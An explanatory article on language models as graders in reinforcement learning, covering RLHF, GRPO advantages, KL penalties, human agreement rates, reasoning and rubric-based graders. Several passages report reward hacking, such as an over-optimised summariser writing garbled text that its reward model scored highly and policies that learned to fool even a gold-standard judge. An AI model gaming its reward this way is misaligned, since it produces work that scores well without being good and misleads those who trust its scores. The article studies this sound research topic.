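# Language models as graders in reinforcement learning: rewarding style, helpfulness and other qualities no program can check

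## Why some training rewards have to come from another model

Developers use reinforcement learning to further train language models that have already learned to write by predicting text. In each round, the model being trained, called the policy, writes one or more responses to a prompt. Each response receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The reward is the only information the procedure contains about what a good response is.

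For some prompts, a short program can supply the reward. If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, the program compares the final answer with 408 and returns 1 or 0. If the prompt asks for a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died, a program can count the words and look for the father's name, but it can't determine whether the letter is kind or whether part of it would upset the colleague. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when an objective measurement against a definitive ground truth can settle whether the answer is correct, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Style, tone and most of what people mean by helpfulness are non-verifiable in this sense. Many responses have both verifiable and non-verifiable qualities. For example, a program might be able to check claims in an explanation of a theorem, but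 not whether the explanation presents them in a sensible order and a suitable tone.

People can judge a condolence letter, so in principle they could assign the rewards themselves, but training requires too many for this to be practical. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of a 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts, reports that the policy wrote and received rewards for one million summaries. The project's hired labellers produced about 65,000 comparisons over thousands of hours, so another model has to do the scoring. A model whose judgement serves as the reward is called a grader or, depending on how it works, a reward model, an LLM judge or a verifier.

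### From human comparisons to model graders

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set the pattern with their Reddit project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They showed labellers two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and trained a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model gives each summary a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that a labeller would prefer one summary to the other. They then trained the policy to earn high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

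Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same method to a wide range of instructions, from brainstorming to rewriting, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their roughly forty contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. People preferred responses from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model more often than those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

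Reward models in ordinary RLHF are trained on human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the labels for harmlessness with a language model's choices. The model read two responses together with a principle from a list of about ten, and picked the response that fitted the principle better. These choices were then used to train the reward model. For harmlessness, people contributed a short list of written principles instead of tens of thousands of labels, but they still labeled responses for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues point out that the reward in ordinary RLHF already "comes from an AI preference model", since no person looks at the individual responses during training.

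The next step was to use graders without special training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 and other general models to compare two answers or score one. They wanted a cheap way to evaluate chatbots, but the same verdicts can also serve as rewards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that a language model can either label preferences from which a reward model learns or supply the reward directly while the policy trains. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) reports that for open-ended tasks, developers now often use the language model's reward directly and give it written criteria for grading.

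### From a score to a change in the policy

The score does not act on the policy as it stands. A training algorithm first converts it into an advantage, a positive or negative number that sets how far the update pushes a response up or down. One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original work), and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

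advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four condolence letters and the grader scores them 7, 7, 6 and 8. The mean is 7. The squared distances from it are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, and the square root of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of about 0.71. Both letters with a 7 get an advantage of 0. The 6 gets −1.41 and the 8 gets +1.41. The update makes the wording of the 8 more probable and that of the 6 less so, and it learns nothing from the other two. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the result depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squares would give ±1.22.)

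Scores of 3, 3, 2 and 4 would have produced the same update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers", so a grader that scores every answer two points too high does no harm. *DeepSeekMath* observes that this suits reward models trained on comparisons, because their training data only ranked answers to the same question.

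A grader's errors do damage when they differ between members of a group. Suppose a grader with a slight bias towards bullet points scores four letters that a careful reader would call equally good. It gives the three plain letters 7 and the bulleted one 7.1. The mean is 7.025 and the standard deviation only 0.043, so the bulleted letter gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The bias of 0.1 points therefore produces a larger advantage than a full point of quality did in the first example.

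That push is large because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages wherever scores vary little. The textbook reports a 2025 proposal to leave the division out, which weakens the signal from hard questions on which only a few responses succeed. Without the division, the bulleted letter's advantage would shrink to 0.075 but remain positive. If the grader has the same bias on every prompt, these small pushes all go in the same direction and add up over thousands of prompts, whereas random errors tend to cancel.

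A good policy also tends to produce near-ties. *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that many satisfactory responses may receive the same maximum score although they differ in subtle ways. If all the scores in a group are identical, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. When the scores are almost identical, the update depends on whatever caused the small differences, whether or not it has anything to do with quality.

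### Proxy rewards, reference rewards and reward hacking

A grader's scores are most dependable on text that resembles what it learned from, and training moves the policy away from such text. Stiennon and colleagues therefore charged the policy for drifting from the model it started as:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the grader's score for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes that response, π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of writing it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain response, the penalty for that response is 2.3β, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. The average of this log ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ,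 so the penalty is called the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of output and keeps its responses close to those in the reward model's training data.

The penalty is optional. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left it out by default when training policies against language-model graders, because they had not seen it improve the results. *DeepSeekMath* kept the penalty but moved it from the reward to the training objective, with a coefficient of 0.04.

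The policy trains on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want. OpenAI described its summarisation reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences", and showed what can happen when a policy is over-optimised for it. A 28-year-old had asked Reddit whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The over-optimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with an obscene plea to change some policy the post never mentioned. The reward model scored text like this highly. This is called reward hacking, which means that the proxy reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls.

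The proxy reward cannot reveal reward hacking, because the responses that exploit it score well. To notice the problem, developers need a reference reward, a more trusted score that they use to check the policy but not to train it. It can come from people, a stronger grader or a panel. Liu and colleagues used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller graders to imitate it. When they trained policies with some of these graders, the training reward kept climbing while the gold-standard score began to drop. A reference reward can also be wrong. In the same experiments, other policies learned to write responses that fooled the gold-standard judge as well.

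### How often people agree with each other

Human judgement is the usual standard for checking all these scores, but people who read the same two responses often choose differently. In the summarisation project, the researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and labellers agreed with the researchers on 77%. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of its training data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

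Raw percentages also overstate agreement, because some of it happens by chance. Two people who choose between two labels by tossing coins agree half the time. If 95% of items deserve the same label, two people who guess that label 95% of the time agree on about 90% of items. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa correct for this. On both, 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) warn in *Rating Roulette* that comparisons of graders with people often omit the correction and so can overestimate agreement. They cite SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people rated from 1 to 5. Kappa was only 0.492 among crowd workers and 0.413 among experts in their first round, though it rose to 0.713 in the experts' second round.

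Much of the disagreement between people is about whether two answers differ enough to pick a winner. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed on 81% of comparisons without ties, but on 63% when ties counted as a possible verdict (chance would give 33%). In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and their overall agreement (alpha) was 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Where both picked a winner, average agreement (kappa) was 0.68. In these close cases, GRPO can turn a tiny difference in score into a full-sized training update.

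Agreement between annotators also depends on the task and on how the dataset was made. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed only 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each conversation turn and were unanimous on about a quarter of them. By contrast, the preference dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had a weighted kappa of 0.890. Some of the agreement in published data comes from removing dissenting ratings. In its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the makers kept only the three annotators most in agreement on each sample and added rounds of quality review. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at the preferences of HelpSteer2's individual annotators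 and found a kappa of 0.389, and 0.268 in a second collection of real user requests.

Disagreement among people limits how often a grader can match their judgments. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons without ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4 didn't need better judgment than a person to do this. If a share p of people side with the majority on a question, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.81 when p is about 0.89. A grader that always returned the majority's verdict would therefore match a random individual at most about 89% of the time. No grader could do better, because the remaining mismatches come from people disagreeing with each other.

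When no program can check a quality, grading it correctly can thus mean little more than agreeing with the majority of a particular group, so the choice of group matters. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not to human values in general. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) adds that preferences from non-expert annotators cannot certify expert quality.

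Graders can also make errors when most human annotators agree. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance, tested models on pairs of creative texts that had no factual or grammatical faults and no large differences in length. In every pair, at least two of three trained annotators favoured the same text. Conventional reward models, which output only a score, picked that text 52.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Three models that write out their reasoning before choosing scored 81.8%, 63% and 57% on the English pairs.

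## How a grader turns a response into a number

ByteDance's creative-writing test compared graders that output only a score with graders that reason in writing first. Graders also differ in whether they read one response at a time or several together, and in whether they have a good answer to compare with. These choices affect how accurate the reward is and how much compute it takes, which matters when a training run needs a million rewards or more.

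### Scores learned from comparisons

A scalar reward model, the kind Stiennon and colleagues used, starts as an ordinary language model. Its final layer assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. The resulting model reads the prompt x and the response y and returns a score r(x, y) without writing any text.

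The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, links these scores to the labellers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, a paper from Meta about training with model graders, give the standard loss (the quantity that training reduces) for each pair:

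loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose a labeller prefers one condolence letter to another, and the model scores the chosen letter 2 and the rejected one 1. The loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction to the model nearly three times as strong. A pair in which the chosen letter already scores three points higher has almost no further effect.

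When labellers disagree, the gap between the two scores is smaller. If four in five labellers prefer warm letters to formal ones, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts an 80% chance that the warm letter is preferred, which means a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39 points. An even split pushes the gap towards zero.

The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Giving each response a single number also always implies a consistent ranking, so the model can't represent a group of labellers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

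Scalar reward models take little compute to run because they produce a score in one pass through the network. Most of the expense is in collecting the comparisons. Their main weakness is that a label records only which letter won, not why. If the winning letters in the data tend to be longer, the model can reduce its loss by rewarding length. Whitehouse and colleagues argue that without a reasoning step these models are prone to reward hacking and generalise poorly to unfamiliar text.

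### Reading a score from a prompted model

A general-purpose language model can grade without this training. The developer gives it the user's request, the response, a description of what makes a response good and a scale. Liu and colleagues asked the model for a whole number from 0 to 9. Their instructions stressed precise instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers added a rule against responses designed to win high scores, because policies in their early trials tended to write such responses.

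The simplest way to get a reward is to take the score the grader writes, but this discards information. Before it writes a score, the model computes a probability for each possible one. Suppose it gives a letter a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. The most likely score is 7. The expected score weights each possibility by its probability:

expected score = 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

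Another letter might have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. Its most likely score is also 7, but its expected score is 6.9. If these two letters formed a GRPO group, the most likely scores would tie and the policy would learn nothing. The expected scores would give the better letter an advantage of +1 and the other −1. For this reason, Liu and colleagues used the expected score as their training reward, after rescaling the probabilities of the ten permitted scores to add up to 1.

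Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the accuracy of a grader's expected verdict with that of its most likely one. They tested GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses for which the better one was known. The expected verdict was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across different models, prompts and types of task. When the graders scored responses one at a time without reasoning, using the expected verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

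Ties explain nearly all of that gain. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and Wang and colleagues counted a tie as half a correct answer. The expected score picked the right response in 72% of those tied pairs. Raising accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 72% adds 3.7 points overall, close to the 4 observed. Llama tied on 35% of pairs, and the expected score was right on 69% of them, which adds 6.7 of the 7.1 points observed.

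A finer scale did not reduce ties when the grade was the most likely score. With 99 possible scores, GPT-4o tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range of scores depends on the grader and the dataset, but that using the whole distribution usually beats taking a single score.

A developer can also use the distribution to penalise uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a measure of how far the possible scores fall below the average. For the letter with an expected score of 7.1, this deduction is about 0.5, which lowers its score to 6.6 and puts it below a letter that the grader was certain deserved a 7. The adjustment improved accuracy on RewardBench by about half a point for both GPT-4o and Llama when they scored responses one at a time.

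All these tests involved choosing between finished responses, and Wang and colleagues did not use the scores to train a policy. In training, the extra precision has a drawback, because the expected score reflects a grader's small biases as well as its small preferences, and GRPO can amplify either. Computing the expected score also requires the grader's token probabilities, which are easy to get from open models but not always available through commercial interfaces.

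### Comparing responses with each other

A pointwise grader sees one letter at a time and has to apply the same standard to each. A pairwise grader receives both letters in one prompt and either names the better one or scores them side by side. Whether seeing both letters helps depends on the grader. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it chose between two responses and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% with separate scores, but at best 74.2% when it named a winner. They suggest that only a strong grader can make good use of the extra context.

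Pairwise grading also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask the grader twice, swapping the order the second time. If it picks the first response both times, its verdicts contradict each other, and a developer who looks only at the verdicts has to treat the result as a tie.

When swapping the order of two responses changes the grader's verdict, the probabilities often contain enough information to break the tie. Suppose the grader gives letter A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The verdicts are A and then B, but the average probability for A is 65%, so A wins. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a prompt that allowed ties and asked for reasoning, Wang and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from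 56.7% to 73.1%.

Whitehouse and colleagues turn pairwise verdicts into a reward for each response by comparing every response in a group with every other and averaging the scores each one receives. A group of n responses contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so grading each pair in both orders takes n(n − 1) gradings. A group of 8 needs 56 gradings, compared with 8 for a pointwise grader. A group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, needs 4,032. Liu and colleagues worked mainly with pointwise graders because pairwise grading requires so many more gradings.

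A method that needs fewer gradings is to pick one response at random as a pivot and compare all the others with it. For a group of n responses, this takes 2(n − 1) gradings, or 14 for a group of 8 and 126 for a group of 64. The rewards depend partly on which response becomes the pivot. If it is a very bad letter, the grader may give all the others similarly high scores, which makes it hard to tell which of them is best.

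Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, which summarizes the RLLM project, compares pointwise grading, comparison against a pivot, all pairs and groups of three as rewards for the same policy. On the difficult prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, more comparisons produced better policies. In the other categories, pairwise grading already gave most of the benefit. The extra comparisons are therefore easier to justify for hard requests than for ordinary ones.

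A grader can also rank a whole list of responses at once. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the six responses to each prompt in MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, and asked for a ranking. Its rankings matched human preferences on 86.8% of pairs. When they asked it to work through all the pairwise comparisons before writing the list, agreement fell to 83.7%. Direct ranking is efficient, but it had the most position bias of the list methods they tried, and testing every presentation order is impractical when there are many responses.

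### Graders that reason before the verdict

A reasoning grader writes an analysis of the response before giving a score, but the training algorithm uses only the score. In principle, writing the analysis lets the grader detect problems it would miss if it scored the response immediately, such as a condolence letter mentioning a father's illness that the family has kept private.

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining a verdict before giving it makes graders more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that asking for a brief explanation first often hurt accuracy. With expected scores, graders did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 79.3% on RewardBench without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

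They attribute the loss to a narrower score distribution. Once a grader has written that a letter is "warm but slightly generic", the score is nearly settled, and the probabilities no longer reflect the uncertainty that was there before it wrote the analysis. With GPT-4o, the average spread of pointwise scores on RewardBench fell by more than half. The expected score then gives little information beyond the most likely score. A different analysis might have led to a different score, but a single run can't show this.

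Liu and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason at length. Most of these models agreed better with the gold-standard grader when they reasoned. The exception was the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, which often skipped the reasoning even when the researchers switched it on. Wang and colleagues tested only short explanations from models without this kind of training, and used one prompt design for each type of grading, so their result is weak evidence about graders that have learned to reason.

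Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason about grades in much the same way as it teaches mathematics. Whether a letter is kind has no answer key, but whether a grader's score matches a known label does. Two graders from 2025, DeepSeek-GRM and Meta's J1, use this idea. Whitehouse and colleagues build on J1 in RLLM, which applies reinforcement learning first to the grader and then to the policy. They prepare the grader in four steps:

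1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, scores them.
3. The researchers balance the data so that each score is equally common. Otherwise the grader could do well by always guessing the most frequent one.
4. The grader reasons about each response and predicts its score. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the teacher's score and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO updates it accordingly.

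Whitehouse and colleagues built their main grader from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They collected responses to mathematics and science problems from the 1.7-billion-parameter policy they planned to train, and gpt-oss-120b marked each response correct or incorrect. This gave 18,774 training examples.

Liu and colleagues used a more forgiving reward for their 0-to-9 scale:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² ÷ 81

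Here 81 is the largest possible squared error. A grader that answers 6 when the gold standard is 7 earns 0.99, and one that answers 0 earns 0.40. An invalid answer earns −1. Before reinforcement learning, the graders had learned to imitate the gold-standard model's written reasoning. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning was in formatting, as malformed or endless outputs fell from 5–10% to under 1%. These graders' judgement came mostly from imitation, so it depended on access to a stronger model's reasoning.

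The choice of training responses also matters. Meta trained three graders from the same 32-billion-parameter model, one on the policy's own responses, one on responses from a weaker Llama model and one on responses from a stronger Qwen3 model. Each became more accurate on new responses from its own training source, but only the grader trained on the policy's own responses produced better policies. A developer who chose a grader by these separate accuracy tests could easily have picked the wrong one.

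Whitehouse and colleagues then compared policies trained with their reasoning grader and with a leading scalar reward model. On open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the reasoning grader's policy won 49.2% of comparisons and the scalar model's policy won 47.2%. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, they won 14.7% and 8.5%. However, the reasoning grader had four times as many parameters as the scalar model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Other language models judged the responses on both benchmarks, and they may share some of the grader's preferences.

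Grading takes a lot of compute when the grader reasons. Liu and colleagues allowed their policies up to 2,048 tokens for a response and their graders up to 4,096 tokens for a judgement. They used 32 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the grader, for about 120 hours. After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning graders were about equally accurate against the gold standard, so accuracy alone would not have justified the extra compute, but the policies they trained differed.

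### Giving the grader a reference answer

A mathematics checker compares a response with the right answer. A condolence letter has no single right answer, but a developer can still give the grader an example of a good letter. Shi, Liu and colleagues tested this approach in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), using eleven open models as pairwise graders and reference answers written by GPT-4o. They measured the graders' agreement with human choices on five datasets, averaging over both orders in which the two responses could be presented.

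With a basic prompt and no reference, the graders agreed with people 72.3% of the time. With a reference and detailed instructions for using it, agreement rose to 79.1%. The instructions were to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each response matched its quality, and mark down material that went beyond it.

The large gain came from combining a strong model's answer with clear directions on how to use it. An earlier prompt that included GPT-4o's answer but gave little guidance reached only 74.0%, and the same prompt with an answer written by the grader itself reached 73.3%. A prompt with similarly detailed instructions but no reference answer reached 73.7%.

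Weak graders benefited most. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B only went from 85.2% to 85.9%. References also raised agreement between different graders from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of this agreement may be undesirable, because graders that all use GPT-4o's answer as a reference can all be influenced by its mistakes and its style.

The reference's style is a particular concern when grading qualities such as tone, because good responses can differ in style. One good letter might be brief and formal, while another might tell a story about the father. If the reference is brief, a grader instructed to discourage extra content would mark down the story, even if the colleague would have treasured it. The developer could write references in several styles, but would then have to choose one for each response.

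### When the policy grades itself

Shi and colleagues also used references to let a model train on its own judgements, which is known as self-rewarding. They first taught two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate reference answers by DeepSeek-V3. Generating these answers for 60,000 prompts cost about $40.

Each model then wrote five responses to every prompt and compared all ten pairs, for a total of 600,000 comparisons. The best and worst responses to each prompt became the preferred and rejected examples for direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without computing a separate reward for each. Each model wrote and graded all its responses before DPO began, so the policy couldn't adapt to the grader's verdicts as it can in a GRPO run.

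The table gives the resulting scores on two benchmarks in which a GPT-4-family model compares each response with one from GPT-4.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-grading without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-grading with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
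| Then grading by ArmoRM, a scalar reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Self-grading produced large gains even without references. A model that writes five letters of varying quality can often recognise the best, and training makes letters like it more common. References added another 2 to 6 points, making the self-graded models as good as or slightly better than those trained on ArmoRM's scores. They helped most with coding and mathematics. On creative tasks the benefit was smaller for Qwen but still considerable for Llama. Shi and colleagues suggest that references are harder to use in open-ended tasks and that Llama's more extensive earlier training had prepared it better.

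Reference answers can help even when they come from a weaker model. When Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with answers from GPT-4o-mini, using references beat self-grading alone by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. But Llama scored only 44.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 73.1 when the answers came from the stronger DeepSeek-V3. Much of a self-rewarding model's final quality can therefore depend on another model.

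Meta found that training a 1.7-billion-parameter grader on its own responses brought no improvement over prompting it to grade, whereas the same method made the 32-billion-parameter grader about 10 percentage points more accurate. Meta concludes that the grader needs to be clearly more capable than the policy. The results of Shi and colleagues don't contradict this, because Meta tested whether a small grader improves with training, not whether a policy can gain from grading itself.

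When a policy grades its own responses, it may show self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text. A uniform bonus for the policy's own text would cancel out within a GRPO group, since the policy wrote every response. But if the policy favoured the responses most typical of its writing, training could make that writing more uniform.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a self-grading reward to train Kimi K2, a large production model released in 2025. The model ranked its own responses to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. The developers first trained it to grade on collections of preference data. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating the grader with results from tasks that have checkable answers, so that its judgement would improve along with the policy. This method assumes that skill in judging mathematics or code carries over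 to judging prose.

Moonshot used model graders more widely in the next version. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), it used them for chat, coding and search, and for the documents and other artefacts its agents produce. Where a program could check part of a task, the model's judgement supplemented that check. The graders assessed helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail and visual appeal, among other qualities. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics, or lists of criteria, to make reward hacking harder. Its training algorithm leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

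The data-labelling company Kili Technology reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 also replaced scalar reward models with a generative one, a grader that writes out its judgement. This reduced the need for large-scale human labelling, but DeepSeek still needed evaluation data built around rubrics.

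## Rubrics: grading one criterion at a time

Moonshot's graders worked from rubrics. A rubric breaks a broad judgement, such as how good a condolence letter is, into narrower questions, such as whether the letter mentions something specific about the person who died. The grader usually answers each question with yes or no, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. Developers can read and change the criteria in a rubric, whereas a scalar reward model's criteria are hidden in its parameters.

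### Who writes the criteria

People can write the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used human-written rubrics for about 3,400 training prompts, with roughly 10 criteria for an everyday request and 18 for a science problem. Writing rubrics by hand for larger datasets would take too much labour, so developers usually have a language model write them.

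A model that sees only the prompt tends to write generic criteria, so researchers also show it one or more answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supplied a reference answer to each question and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) had a large model read several responses of uneven quality and list the ways they could fail. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also started from reference responses, then merged criteria from several models, because a single model's rubric leaves out whatever that model overlooks.

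Rubrics written by a model work better for training when the model has seen a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small policy on different rubrics and scored it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the criteria. The policy scored 35.9% with rubrics from a model that saw reference answers, 32.0% with rubrics from a model that didn't, and 34.8% with rubrics written by humans. For a condolence letter, though, criteria drawn from one good example may just describe that example's style.

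### Computing the reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows:

R = [Σ₊ w · g + Σ₋ |w| · (1 − g)] ÷ Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum marked + covers the positive criteria, and the sum marked − covers the negative ones. A response earns credit for each fault it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

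Suppose the prompt asks for a condolence letter and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls something particular about the father | 4 | yes | yes |
| Offers a specific kind of help | 2 | no | yes |
| Stays under 200 words | 1 | yes | yes |
| Compares the loss with one of the writer's own | −3 | no | yes |

The total weight is 10. Letter A scores (4 + 0 + 1 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.8, and letter B scores (4 + 2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A program can check the word count, but the other three criteria need a grader.

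Rezaei and colleagues subtract the weight of each fault from the credit and divide by the positive weights only. This gives letter A a score of 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 and letter B a score of (7 − 3) ÷ 7 = 0.57. For any one rubric, the two versions differ only in scale and by a constant, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both unless the developer leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

If the scores for each criterion are simply added, a response can make up for a serious fault with several small merits. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, therefore give some criteria a veto. If the fourth criterion had a veto, letter B would earn nothing. Huang and colleagues also limit how much a response can gain by excelling on a single criterion.

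Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which left the grader to weigh the criteria. This beat the weighted sum overall, although it makes the reward harder to explain. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels didn't hurt (38.8% on HealthBench, against 37.2% with them), and neither did removing the criteria about faults. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric in advance has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

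### What training on rubrics achieves

*Rubrics as Rewards* reports relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over policies trained on a single overall score without a rubric. The improvements were smaller over policies trained with a grader that compared each response with a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench responses, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect what this grader rewards. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key.

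The checklist study used 130,000 requests from real conversations. A 72-billion-parameter model scored each response on every checklist item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, they averaged its result with the model's. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Of the reward sources compared, only the checklists improved the policy on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests detailed instructions, the policy's score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with the same grader but no checklist lowered the score to 76.1, so the gain depended on the checklist. On AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, however, a conventional reward model produced a much higher win rate, 44.8% against 36.2% for the checklists.

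One of the benchmarks, FollowBench, scores requests about style separately. The policy met every constraint in 90.7% of these requests, up from 87.3%. The gain was larger for constraints on content, from 60.0% to 66.4%.

Huang and colleagues targeted style more directly. They built a bank of over 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples. One rubric, for a "plain narrative" style, lists criteria such as understated emotion, concrete detail and short, simple sentences. It uses scores from 1 to 5 and warns against formulaic writing. The model gained an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. The model gained 4.1 and 4.5 points on the two writing benchmarks.

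Its score on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a model followed exact instructions, fell by 1.9 points. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for the same model, with better open-ended writing but lower scores on IFEval and a second instruction-following test. Huang and colleagues had already noticed that training on strict constraints and creative tasks together often made the policy worse overall, so they trained on the constraints first.

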